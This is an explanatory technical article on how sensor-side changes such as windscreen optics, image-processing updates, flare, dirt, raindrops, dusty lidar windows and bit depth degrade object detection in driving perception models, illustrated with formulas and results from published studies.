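# How changes in cameras, lidars and image processing degrade driving perception unnoticed

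## What is a sensor-side shift, and in what sense is it hidden?

A driving perception model is a neural network that uses sensor data to identify which objects are in the scene, where they are and often how fast they are moving. It learns to do this from recorded drives in which people or software have labelled the objects. When the data it receives in use differ from this training data, engineers call the difference a domain shift. The familiar cases are caused by changes outside the car, such as snow for a model trained in a dry climate. In a sensor-side shift, the scene stays the same, but the sensor, its mounting, its condition or the processing of its data changes.

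The camera that supplied a model's training data records a street on a dry afternoon, with a van at the kerb, a cyclist, and two pedestrians at a crossing. Engineers then update the camera's image processing and run the same sensor readings through the new software. An annotator would draw the same boxes in both pictures. But the shadows are lighter, the edges crisper and the van a slightly different red, so nearly every pixel value that reaches the model has changed.

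Owners of Tesla cars saw something like this in 2023. The trade site InsideEVs reported one user's comparison of clips from before and after an update to the company's driver-assistance software: the newer clip had more natural colours and better sharpness. (Saved clips don't reveal what the driving model itself received, so the example proves only that an update can change footage.)

### From the street to the model's input

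Light reaches many forward-facing cameras through the windscreen. The glass is curved, so it acts as an extra lens, and manufacturers cannot fully control its curvature and thickness over small areas, as Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) explain in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*. Optical engineers describe the effect with a point spread function, the smear that a single point of light leaves on the sensor. The image is then a convolution:

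recorded image = ideal image ∗ point spread function

A windscreen blurs each point of the scene into a small smear, and these smears add up in the image. The smear differs from one windscreen to another. Wolf and colleagues describe two ordinary ways it can change between training and deployment. A developer may collect training data with a camera on the roof and later mount the camera behind glass, or train on one car model and deploy on another. Earlier work they cite found that windscreen aberrations cut traffic-sign classification accuracy by up to ten per cent.

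Behind the windscreen, the camera's lens focuses light onto the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive pixels that cannot distinguish colours by themselves. A mosaic of tiny filters over the grid lets each pixel record one colour. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green pixels. Carmakers also use variants with clear pixels that admit all colours, according to *SoK*, a survey of the camera pipeline in autonomous vehicles by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024). One such variant, RCCB, replaces both green pixels with clear ones.

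A readout circuit then converts the light measurements into digital values, often row by row. Many automotive sensors also extend the range of brightness they can record, either by giving each pixel several light-sensitive elements or by merging exposures with different settings. The result is called RAW data, although Kühr and colleagues note that many chips already correct faulty pixels or reduce noise before they output it. RAW data also reflect properties of the device. *RAWild* (2026), which proposes a detector for RAW images from different cameras, lists spectral sensitivity, bit depth and filter layout among these properties.

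The image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's raw output into a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the conventional stages. Demosaicing uses neighbouring pixels to estimate the two colours that each pixel did not record. White balance scales the three colour channels so that grey surfaces look grey under the current lighting, and a 3×3 matrix corrects the remaining colour differences. Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrow range of an ordinary image.

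Tone mapping shows how much one setting can matter. A common form is a gamma curve, which takes each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises it to the power 1/γ. A dark coat with a brightness of 0.10 gets a pixel value of 90 on a scale from 0 to 255 when γ = 2.2, but 71 when γ = 1.8. A bright wall at 0.80 moves only from 230 to 225. The change therefore mostly affects the dark parts of the picture, where a pedestrian at dusk would be.

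Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that the original electrical signal limits what processing can achieve, so no ISP setting can add detail that the sensor did not capture. The exposure settings behind that signal also change, because software commonly uses the finished image to choose the exposure for later ones. Automatic exposure usually aims for a picture that pleases people, which may not suit a model.

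### How a lidar makes a point cloud

A lidar supplies its own light. It sends out a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and converts the delay into a distance:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A lidar pulse reflected by a wall 50 metres away returns after about 333 billionths of a second. The lidar combines this delay with the pulse's direction to locate a point in three dimensions, and also records the strength of the reflection. The points from one sweep form a point cloud.

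Rotating lidars stack lasers and detectors above one another and turn the stack, or a mirror, through a full circle. The number of scan lines is the beam count, typically 16, 32, 64 or 128, according to *HALS* (2022), a paper on filling in sparse lidar data. The vertical field of view is the angle between the lowest and highest lines. Together they determine how many points land on an object. If a lidar spreads 64 beams evenly over 40 degrees, neighbouring lines are about 0.63 degrees apart. If it also fires every 0.2 degrees as it turns, two or three lines of about ten points each land on the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 50 metres. With 32 beams over the same angle, only one or two lines land on it. At 25 metres, the 64-beam lidar puts roughly four times as many points on the car as at 50 metres.

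Whether a pulse returns at all depends on its strength. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give an approximate formula for the received power, which up to a constant is:

received power ∝ (E × η × A × β × T) ÷ r²

Here E is the pulse energy, η the efficiency of the whole device, A the area of the receiving optics, β the reflectance of the target, T the share of light that survives the trip through the air, and r the distance. Fog lowers T and an ageing laser lowers E, and the two are interchangeable in the formula. If a laser loses 19 per cent of its pulse energy while the road stays the same, its maximum detection range for a given surface in clear air falls by 10 per cent.

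### Scene, sensor state and input

The lidar formula mixes properties of the world with properties of the device, and so does every camera image. A simple model keeps them apart:

x = g(s, c)

The scene s covers the objects, their positions, the daylight and the weather. The sensor's state c covers everything from the windscreen and the mounting to the software settings. The function g stands for the physics and processing that combine s and c into x, the input the model receives.

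The idea is older than current driving models. Amos Storkey's opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) opens with a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other makers' cameras, and asks whether the company should worry. Storkey describes an underlying quantity x₀ that we observe only as x = f(x₀), where the map f can differ between training and use. He reserves the term "domain shift" for this case, while most later authors use it for any mismatch. Similarly, in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), Castro, Walker and Glocker use "acquisition shift" for cases where the scanner changes but the anatomy does not, and "population shift" for cases where the patients differ.

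The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in daylight without snow. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for specifying ODDs, groups these conditions into static and dynamic attributes.

In the notation above, an ODD of this kind restricts s, while a sensor-side shift changes c. Suppose a car drives the same roads in the same weather before and after an ISP update. The distribution of x changes but the distribution of s does not, so a log of road type, weather and time of day would show no difference. The shift is hidden in the sense that it does not appear in a description of the scene. Other measurements may still reveal it. For example, an engineer who plotted average pixel brightness by date might find the update quickly.

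Researchers' definitions differ on whether the right answer for a given x can change when the sensor does. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, classifies changed sensor characteristics as covariate shift, which assumes that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. In Storkey's account, the right answer for a given x also changes whenever f changes. The survey's assumption is often good enough for drawing boxes on an image, since a pedestrian in a slightly darker picture is still a pedestrian. It can fail for estimating distance. A figure 100 pixels tall might be an adult 17 metres away through one lens and 34 metres away through a lens with twice the focal length, even though the two images can be practically identical.

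The distinction between s and c is also sometimes unclear. The same shower puts rain in the air, which is part of s, and drops on the lens, which are part of c. Automatic exposure makes c depend on s, so nightfall changes both. The model is still useful for working out what a clean experiment has to hold fixed.

Comparing scores across two public driving datasets does not hold the scene fixed, because the cities and traffic differ as well as the cameras. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. They built CamShift, a simulated dataset in which two sets of six cameras record every scene at the same time. One set is positioned as on an SUV, and the other is 50 centimetres lower and closer together, as on a small car. Baek and colleagues held the scene fixed with a physical camera. In a dark room, they showed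 2,000 pictures on a screen and photographed each one repeatedly with different light and camera settings, taking about 202,000 shots in all. Neither set-up is a real street, but both let a researcher attribute a change in the score to c, as long as the room light in the second also stays fixed.

### Passing, sudden and gradual changes

Some sensor changes are temporary. Flare from a low sun or a droplet on the lens moves c away from its normal value for seconds or minutes. Other changes are sudden and lasting, such as new ISP settings, a replacement windscreen or a lidar from another supplier. Still others are gradual, such as ageing and calibration drift, which is the growing error in the stored values for a sensor's optics, position or orientation.

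These patterns combine two distinctions used in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which classifies faults in cameras, lidars and radars. The first, from the safety standard ISO 26262, separates permanent, intermittent and transient faults. The second separates sudden lidar failures from slow degradation.

The timing of a change determines which comparison could expose it. A droplet stands out against the frames just before it. After an update, each new frame resembles the last, so the change shows only in comparison with recordings from before the update. Slow drift is even harder to detect because last month's recordings already contain most of the error. Dirt can build up over weeks or land in an instant as a splash of mud, so the cause alone doesn't determine the timing. Possenti and colleagues find that public datasets of difficult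 driving conditions concentrate on weather and underrepresent hardware, calibration and firmware faults, which probably biases the available evidence towards temporary changes.

### How researchers score detection

Most measurements of the damage use average precision (AP). A detector outputs boxes, each with an object class and a confidence value, and evaluators compare them with the annotators' boxes. They usually count two boxes as a match if their overlap, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, reaches a set threshold. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, the two share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The detector has found the car if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7 it has both missed the car and raised a false alarm.

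Suppose an image contains four cars and the detector outputs five boxes. Evaluators go through the boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest. After each box, they calculate the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of the four cars found so far).

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
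| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each of the four cars accounts for a quarter of the recall. The simplest version of AP takes the precision each time the detector finds a new car, multiplies it by 0.25, and adds up the results, which gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth car adds nothing because the detector never found it.

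Suppose a sensor change shifts the box with confidence 0.60 sideways by those 20 pixels and alters nothing else. At a threshold of 0.7, that box no longer counts, and AP drops by 19 points to 0.50. At a threshold of 0.5, AP does not change. Because the measured loss depends on the threshold the test designer chose, losses from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes. A detector with an AP of 0.69 for cars and 0.45 for pedestrians has an mAP of 0.57, which many papers write as 57. Differences in mAP are in points, not percentages of the original score. In *UniISP* (2026), for instance, a system trained on images from a Sony camera scored 32.1 mAP on images from a Nikon, 2.1 points below a baseline trained on the Nikon's own RAW data. That gap is about 6 per cent of the baseline's score.

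## What do flare, dirt and water droplets do to detection?

Some sensor-side shifts begin before light reaches the pixels. A low sun, a splash of mud or a few raindrops on the glass can spoil a camera's picture within a second.

### How stray light spoils a picture

A camera lens contains several glass elements, and each of their surfaces reflects a little light, about 4 per cent if the glass is uncoated. Light that bounces back off one surface and forward again off another still reaches the image sensor, but in the wrong place, where it forms a blurred disc or polygon called a ghost. With uncoated glass, the ghost contains only 4 per cent of 4 per cent of the original light, or 0.16 per cent. But the sun's disc is several hundred thousand times brighter than sunlit asphalt, so even its ghost can easily outshine the road. Because the elements share one axis, the ghosts of a single light usually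 line up across the picture.

Anti-reflective coatings weaken these ghosts. But cameras on automated vehicles typically have simpler lenses without such coatings, because of cost and size (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024, *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*).

Light can also scatter, for instance off grease or dust on the outer glass, and spread into streaks and halos. In *FlareX*, a dataset for training software to remove flare, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that wiping the lens may suppress scattering flare but cannot remove ghosts, which form inside the lens.

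Some stray light spreads so thinly that it has no visible shape. It covers the picture like a veil, and engineers call it veiling glare. Alam and colleagues describe how a point of light spreads with a glare spread function:

g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

Here r is the distance from the point where the light should land. The first term is the light that lands there. The second is the halo around it, with p₂ setting its strength and p₃ and p₄ setting how quickly it fades. As with windscreen blur, the recorded image is the ideal image convolved with this function. But the halo can reach across the whole frame, so the function has to be twice the size of the image.

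Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 20 and the road behind it 60, on a sensor that can record values up to 255. A veil of 100 raises them to 120 and 160, so the road goes from three times as bright as the coat to only a third brighter. If the strength of the veil were known, software could subtract it, although the extra light also adds random noise. With a veil of 240, both values exceed the limit and the sensor records 255 for each, which erases the difference between coat and road. No later processing can undo this saturation.

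### Why dirt looks soft and water bends the view

A camera focused on traffic cannot focus on a speck of mud on its front glass. Light from each point in the scene enters through the whole lens opening as nearly parallel rays, and the speck blocks only some of them. If the opening is 4 millimetres wide and the speck 2 millimetres, the speck removes at most a quarter of the light for any pixel. It therefore appears as a grey blot without an outline. A patch of mud wider than the opening blacks out the middle of the blot, but the edge still fades gradually.

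Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo, imitate this with a mask m that runs from 0 for clean glass to 1 for opaque dirt:

soiled image = (1 − m) × clean image + m × dirt

They smooth the mask so that the edges of each blot come out semi-transparent, as they do on a real lens.

Water behaves differently because it lets light through. *Waterdrop Stereo* (2016), which reconstructs scenes from the small images inside drops, treats each drop as a fisheye lens that warps the view through it. A pixel covered by a drop therefore still receives light, but from another part of the scene, perhaps bright sky instead of dark road. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) traces rays through simulated drops on a pane 20 to 40 centimetres in front of the camera. It then blurs the drops, since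 the camera focuses on the scene, and reproduces the dark bands at the rims of real drops.

Autofocus can lock onto the raindrops instead of the scene, leaving the drops sharp and the whole background blurred. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) collects photographs of this kind. Earlier raindrop datasets mostly lacked them, and also lacked photographs of drops at night. A camera with fixed focus avoids this failure.

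Soiling can be opaque, like mud, or semi-transparent, like water, and the type determines which tasks suffer. In one image from Uřičář and colleagues, a large drop covers part of a bus and the road beside it. The detector still finds the bus, but the software that labels the road surface fails badly in the same area. Thick mud also dries quickly and stays in one place, whereas water and foam move across the picture.

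### A dirty window on a lidar

A lidar pulse crosses the sensor's window on the way out and again on the way back. If a film of dust lets through half the light each time, only a quarter of the usual power returns. Maximum range is proportional to the square root of the received power, so it halves.

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a survey by Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), cites tests in which a nearly even layer of dust cut a scanner's maximum range by 75 per cent. This implies that the dusty window passed only about a quarter of the light in each direction. The survey reports smaller losses for water. A drop half as wide as the lidar's aperture reduces the signal by about 25 per cent, which would shorten the range by 13 per cent. Small drops reduce the signal by up to about 50 per cent, which would shorten the range by up to 29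 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that condensation, whose droplets are smaller still, may reduce the signal by more than half.

The weakest returns disappear first, so a dusty lidar loses dark and distant objects while the rest of the point cloud looks normal. It can be hard to tell what caused a gap in the point cloud. Zhang and colleagues found empty areas ahead of and behind the car in driving data from the Canadian winter. They list swirling snow, snow on the lidar's window and meltwater as possible causes, of which only the swirling snow is part of the scene.

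A sensor's construction also affects how well it copes with water. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), water thrown up by a vehicle ahead settled on the sensors and blocked their view around that vehicle. One lidar avoided this because its entire housing spins and flings the drops off. In an older field report, *All Weather Perception* (2016), lidar could operate with a wet cover, but the detector could not recognise people and cars through a wet camera lens. These results concern signal, range and visibility, and don't show how many cars would be missed because of a dusty lidar window.

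### Six detectors and a driving simulator

Direct measurements exist for cameras. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) examines a vehicle camera part by part and lists 26 ways it can fail. Fourteen involve the lens, including flare, dirt, rain, condensation, ice and scratches. Such an analysis normally rates each failure by likelihood and severity, but the researchers could not give credible ratings because they found no reference data.

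They turned most of the list into 130 simulated versions and applied each to several hundred pictures from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded around Karlsruhe. They then ran six detectors on the damaged pictures to find cars. FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50 use one camera. DSGN and Disp R-CNN compare the pictures from two cameras and also output three-dimensional boxes. A detection counted only if it overlapped the true box by at least 70 per cent.

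Flare degraded the single-camera detectors most. Of these four, FastBox was the least affected, falling from an AP of 87 to 60, while SqueezeDet+ fell from 89 to 57. The stereo detectors lost at most 13 points. But Ceccarelli and Secci damaged the pictures from only one of the two cameras. A low sun would usually shine into both, so the advantage of stereo is probably smaller on the road.

For the dirt and rain tests, pictures of soiled lenses, 36 with dirt and five with rain, were pasted over the street scenes. The table gives the AP on the clean scenes, then the average and lowest AP across the pasted versions.

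| Detector | Clean | Dirt, average | Dirt, lowest | Rain, average | Rain, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87 | 86 | 78 | 71 | 38 |
| SqueezeDet | 86 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 33 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 88 | 78 | 74 | 41 |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 21 |
| DSGN, 2D boxes | 90 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 81 |
| DSGN, 3D boxes | 71 | 69 | 66 | 62 | 50 |
| Disp R-CNN, 2D boxes | 90 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 71 |
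| Disp R-CNN, 3D boxes | 58 | 57 | 53 | 48 | 27 |

Most of the dirt made almost no difference. Three detectors got their best score of the whole experiment on a dirty version, by less than a point, which suggests how much these scores vary by chance. Rain lowered scores far more, but the loss depended on the overlay image. ResNet50 scored 87 with one rain overlay and 21 with another. In these tests the effect depended on the size and position of the drops, though Zhang and colleagues write that a single drop on the lens can easily incapacitate a camera. An average loss for "rain on the lens" therefore mostly reflects which images the researchers chose.

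When condensation or ice covered much of the frame, it severely affected all six detectors. The stereo detectors performed better with condensation than with ice, most likely because more of the scene is visible through condensation.

All these failures are synthetic. A pasted raindrop doesn't distort the view behind it as a real one would, and pasted flare appears at a random position and angle. Real sun does the most harm when it is low, near distant cars in the image, so random placement may understate the worst cases. But heavy overlays may be rarer on real cars than in the experiment. The results rank the failures reasonably well for these detectors, which are now old, but they can't predict the loss in detection per kilometre driven.

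Ceccarelli and Secci also damaged the camera feed of a self-driving program in the simulator CARLA. It steered from one small picture at a time, 384 by 160 pixels, and each run ended at the destination, at a collision or when time ran out. They made 150 runs with clean pictures and 150 with each of 17 failures, about 80 hours of simulated driving. Clean pictures led to four collisions. Condensation and a scratched lens were among the worst failures, while dirt, ice and rain had more variable effects. Most collisions happened in turns, and the program could generally still avoid a vehicle straight ahead. (A few runs on straight roads succeeded even with entirely black pictures, because nothing stood in the way.)

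Detection scores can understate how much a scratched lens harms driving. Scratches lowered the six detectors' scores for 2D boxes by only one to six points on average, yet one scratched lens was among the worst failures in the simulator. The driving program was a different model that used much coarser pictures, which may explain part of the difference. But a scratch also stays in the same place in every frame, so its errors can add up over a drive, which tests on single pictures don't capture. The simulator runs didn't include flare because its position would have to follow the sun as the car moved.

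### Traffic signs against the sun

Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) used footage of real sun glare in *GLARE*. From about 40 hours of dashcam video recorded around Orlando, they kept the moments that showed a traffic sign and glare together. This left 18 minutes of video and 2,157 labelled images.

They trained seven detectors on LISA alone, on their own glare images alone, and on both. LISA is a widely used set of American traffic signs without strong sun glare. They then tested all the trained detectors on glare images held back from training. The scores below are averages over the seven detectors. The stricter measure averages mAP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

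| Training images | mAP at threshold 0.5 | mAP over thresholds 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, no glare | 34.7 | 19.4 |
| GLARE | 59.2 | 39.6 |
| Both | 67.9 | 45.3 |

(The paper itself states 42.3 for the last figure, but its scores for the individual detectors average 45.3.)

After training on LISA, scores on the stricter measure varied widely by detector, from 10.0 for YOLOX, a fast detector of a type common in real-time systems, to 31.2 for TOOD. Gray and colleagues could not explain why TOOD held up so well. They also found that starting YOLOv8 from weights trained on a large general image collection helped when the later training included glare and hurt when it did not.

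The 20-point gap between training on LISA and training on GLARE combines the effect of glare with other differences. The LISA images come from other cameras and places. The models trained on glare images also learned from extra copies with added noise, blur and colour changes. For rare sign types, the test set contains the last frames of videos whose earlier frames were available for training, which makes the test easier for the GLARE-trained models. A fair estimate of the effect of glare would need a score on glare-free signs filmed with the same cameras, which the paper doesn't report.

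Retrained detectors found signs in glare that LISA-trained ones missed, so many of the signs were still recoverable and a good part of the loss came from training mismatch. This conclusion applies only to signs that a person could see well enough to draw a box around, because the dataset excludes every sign that the sun had wiped out completely.

### The same street through clean and dirty glass

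The ideal experiment would compare photographs of one street taken at the same moment through clean and dirty glass. Uřičář and colleagues put dirt on camera lenses and sent drivers out, but this gave them no clean version of the same pictures. So they trained a generative network on real soiled images and used it to add dirt to 10,000 clean pictures from WoodScape, Valeo's set of fisheye images. People without experience in the field could not tell the results from real soiling.

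The tests covered segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), applies the overlap measure used for boxes to the pixels of each class and averages the results. A model trained on clean WoodScape pictures scored 56.6 on clean pictures and 34.8 on soiled ones. On Cityscapes, a public set of German street scenes, the score fell from 38.1 to 26.6. Training on soiled pictures instead raised the scores on soiled pictures to 48.2 for WoodScape and 38.0 for Cityscapes.

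Some of that recovery is guesswork. The generated dataset supplies the correct labels for the areas behind the dirt, and the model learned to fill in those areas from their surroundings. A road usually continues behind a blot of mud, so the guess is usually right, but nothing in the surroundings reveals a child standing there. Uřičář and colleagues call the results behind dirt less reliable than those on clean pictures.

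The results are again biased in both directions. The simulated dirt is opaque and imitates deliberately dirtied lenses, so the loss is probably larger than on a typical soiled camera. But real dirt also scatters sunlight across the rest of the picture, which the method leaves unchanged.

*Rainy screens* (2020) obtains exact pairs indoors by photographing Cityscapes pictures on a monitor in dry and rainy conditions. A standard segmentation model scored an mIoU of 79 on the original files, 71 on dry photographs of the monitor and 18 on rainy ones. The loss from rain is 53 points, measured against the dry photographs because they share the flaws of the monitor and camera. Transparent water can therefore be as damaging as mud. However, the experimenters chose how wet the view was, and the set-up exaggerates ordinary drizzle. It also leaves out the glare that wet glass produces in low light, because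 a monitor cannot be as bright as the sun.

Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) collected paired images outdoors for *I Can See Clearly Now*, using a stereo camera with its two lenses close together. They kept one lens dry and let water drops collect on the other. After alignment, the two pictures show practically the same street at the same instant. They used the pairs to develop software that removes drops, and their examples include road markings segmented before and after removal.

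More recent work has produced much test material but few scores. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur, scratches and WoodScape's soiling patterns to nuScenes, a large public driving dataset, with three severity levels for dirt and blur. Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 routines that simulate faults in cameras, lidars and radars. They included example pictures but no accuracy measurements. *Unified Removal of Raindrops and Reflections* (2026) contains real image pairs in which drops and reflections degrade the same picture, which can easily happen with a camera behind a windscreen.

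### Cleaning the glass

*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) reports pedestrian detection rates for a research car with a nozzle beside its camera that blows a curtain of air across the lens. With a clear lens and no rain, a small detector found a pedestrian in every frame. In December rain, it found the pedestrian in 8.3 per cent of frames with the air off and 41.6 per cent with it on.

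Rain in the air, dark clouds and water on the lens all contributed to the fall from 100 to 8.3 per cent. The air curtain acts only on the lens, so the 33 percentage points it restored are a minimum estimate of the share caused by drops on the lens. The estimate is very rough because each condition lasted only 100 seconds and the runs took place one after another.

The parts for the blower system cost less than 100 euros, and one blower can serve several cameras. Sabry and colleagues describe the alternatives as only partly effective or expensive. Water-repellent and water-spreading coatings don't protect a lens in continuous rain, and sprays wear off. Ultrasonic cleaners, which shake drops loose, cost more than 100 euros each and serve only one camera. Heated housings from the film industry can cost several thousand euros.

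In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, an active cleaning system could not keep the view clear close behind another vehicle because spray hit the windscreen continuously. Wipers cannot reach dust inside a lens, and removing it may take a specialist. A cleaning system also needs a trigger, and Valeo uses a separate network trained to recognise soiling.

### Repairing the image

Software can instead try to repair the picture before the detector receives it. Alam and colleagues first measure the glare spread function by photographing a point of light two millimetres wide with several cameras. In each new picture, they look for pixels that should be nearly black in at least one colour and treat any light in those pixels as stray. From this they estimate how bright the saturated areas really were, put those estimates into the picture, and reverse the convolution with the glare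 spread function.

On night-time pictures from a real automated car, this method beat the best competing one by 5.15 per cent in detection, 18.16 per cent in recognising object types and 1.03 per cent in finding lanes. The gains shrank at very high exposures, where glare is strongest. The same researchers also ran more controlled tests on a tunnel scene, using the detector's own output on evenly lit pictures as the reference answers. Those scores therefore measure how well treatment restores the detector's usual behaviour, including its mistakes.

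The side-by-side examples also show that repairing an image can make detection worse. In a small selection of pictures, the detector found 15 objects without treatment, 17 after treatment with the new method, and 13 after treatment with a filter that boosts local contrast. The filter also cut the number of detected lane points from 316 to 12.

Learned methods for removing flare need pairs of pictures with and without it, which are hard to get. Earlier test sets used a picture taken after wiping the lens as the flare-free version. Wiping leaves ghosts in place, so a program that correctly removed a ghost could lose points. Qu and colleagues made 100 real test pairs by blocking the light source with an eye-test paddle, and excluded the area behind the paddle from scoring. For training, they generated 9,500 artificial flares of 95 types and rendered another 3,000 pairs from 3D scenes.

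One network trained on this material came closer to the flare-free pictures than the same network trained on any of four older datasets, with about 27 per cent less squared error per pixel (1.38 decibels) than the runner-up. The evidence for driving is thinner, because Qu and colleagues show pictures in which a detector finds bicycles and motorcycles only after flare removal but give no detection score. A driver would need flare removal most when a very strong light covers much of the frame, but their method leaves visible artefacts in those conditions.

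Two other methods have similar gaps. *LightsOut* (2025) handles flare from lights just outside the picture by first filling in the missing surroundings, so that a flare-removal program has the light source to work with. It improves detection in the examples shown and fails mainly when the whole image is bright or the flare is large. *DFDNet* (2025) improves night-time detection in its examples, but its developers acknowledge that the size and computing demands of such networks make them hard to use on small devices.

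*PaniCar* (2025), a study of glare from emergency vehicle lights, applied existing flare-removal methods to images before passing them to two standard detectors. The detectors' average confidence stayed below 0.6 with every method. The methods also often added more than 40 milliseconds per frame, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

Drop removal has the best measured result. In *Rainy screens*, it raised the segmentation score from 18 to 63, recovering about 85 per cent of the loss caused by the water. However, those drops came from the same indoor set-up, and drops on a moving car in sunlight would probably be harder to remove.

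Retraining the perception model on damaged images adds no delay, but it can make the model less accurate on clean ones. The WoodScape model that Uřičář and colleagues trained on soiled images scored 52.1 on clean images, 4.5 points below the model trained on clean images. They attribute this to the training data, in which dirt covers part of each image and leaves less of the street to learn from.

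## What happens when exposure or image processing changes?

Even when a camera's glass is clean, its picture can change because software decides how long to expose each frame and how to process it. Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* that engineers generally tune image signal processors (ISPs) for human viewers and often choose the settings by eye, so the picture depends partly on who did the tuning. In *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception*, Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019) consider ISP configuration the key factor in image quality for computer vision, but concede that "image quality" is not well defined for that purpose.

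### What each stage does to an edge

If a pedestrian's dark coat has a linear brightness of 0.05 and the road behind it has a brightness of 0.10, the contrast at the edge between them is 0.05. A detector needs edges like this to find the pedestrian's outline.

Demosaicing estimates each pixel's missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It is accurate in smooth areas, where those neighbours are alike. At an edge, such as where a pedestrian's coat meets the road, some neighbours lie on the other side, so the estimate mixes the colours of the coat and the road and can leave a coloured fringe. Demosaicing methods therefore differ most along the outlines of objects.

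Noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels in some way. A plain average over three pixels in a row cuts random noise by about 42 per cent, but it also shrinks a difference of 0.05 between the two pixels at an edge to 0.017. Practical methods try to detect edges and preserve them, but they work less well when the edge is faint and the noise is strong.

If an update raises the white balance's red multiplier from 1.8 to 2.0, every red value that hasn't reached the maximum rises by 11 per cent, and a grey car turns slightly pink.

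The tone curve changes the edge most. With an exponent of 0.3 (a γ of about 3.3), the coat's brightness becomes 0.41 and the road's 0.50, so the contrast between them grows from 0.05 to about 0.09. The same curve reduces the contrast of an edge between 0.80 and 0.85, such as a white van against a bright sky, from 0.05 to less than 0.02.

Sharpening exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its surroundings. If the ISP subtracts a three-pixel average from the tone-mapped picture and adds the difference back at full strength, the contrast between coat and road rises from 0.09 to about 0.16. Sharpening also amplifies any remaining noise.

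JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of patterns, and stores the finest patterns coarsely or not at all. Faint texture disappears, and at strong settings the borders between blocks become visible. The experiments below don't vary compression by itself, so how much it contributes to any loss in perception performance is unknown.

### The same simulated streets through different cameras

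Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, changed one camera property at a time. The Stanford University group generated about 4,000 city scenes and used ray tracing to simulate light passing through a lens to an automotive sensor. Because each scene was a three-dimensional model, they could render it again with a different camera and every object in the same place.

For each condition, they trained Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, from scratch on 3,000 images. They then measured AP for cars, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, on images held back from training. They left pedestrians out of the results because the simulated people looked less realistic than the cars. AP differed by less than a point between repeated training runs.

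For a sense of scale, they also measured what a change of scene costs, using real pictures from Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a large driving dataset. On highway pictures, a model trained in cities scored 0.659 and one trained on highways 0.680, a gap of two points. The reverse transfer cost about the same: on city pictures, the highway model scored 0.671 and the city model 0.695. (The paper gives the city model's loss as 4 per cent because it compares that model's scores on the two test sets, one of which may simply be harder.)

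Changing the colour filters on the simulated sensor lowered scores even less. The group compared a monochrome sensor, an ordinary RGB mosaic and RCCC, a mosaic with one red and three clear pixels. They fed the networks the sensor data without demosaicing, at 10 bits per pixel. Every pairing of training and test filter scored between 0.786 and 0.795. Cars are recognisable by shape, so this result may not apply to traffic lights.

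Bit depth, which sets how many brightness levels a sensor can report, had a much larger effect. An 8-bit sensor has 256 levels and a 10-bit sensor has 1,024. Monochrome models scored 0.786 at either depth when the training and test data had the same bit depth. But the model trained on 8-bit data fell to 0.623 on 10-bit data, and the model trained on 10-bit data fell to 0.717 on 8-bit data. Both formats contain enough information to find the cars, so these losses of 16 and 7 points come from the mismatch between training and test data.

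With an RGB mosaic, some of the losses were far larger:

| Tested on | Trained on 8-bit | Trained on 10-bit | Trained on 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.375 | 0.213 | 0.091 |
| 10-bit | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| 16-bit | 0.034 | 0.718 | 0.792 |

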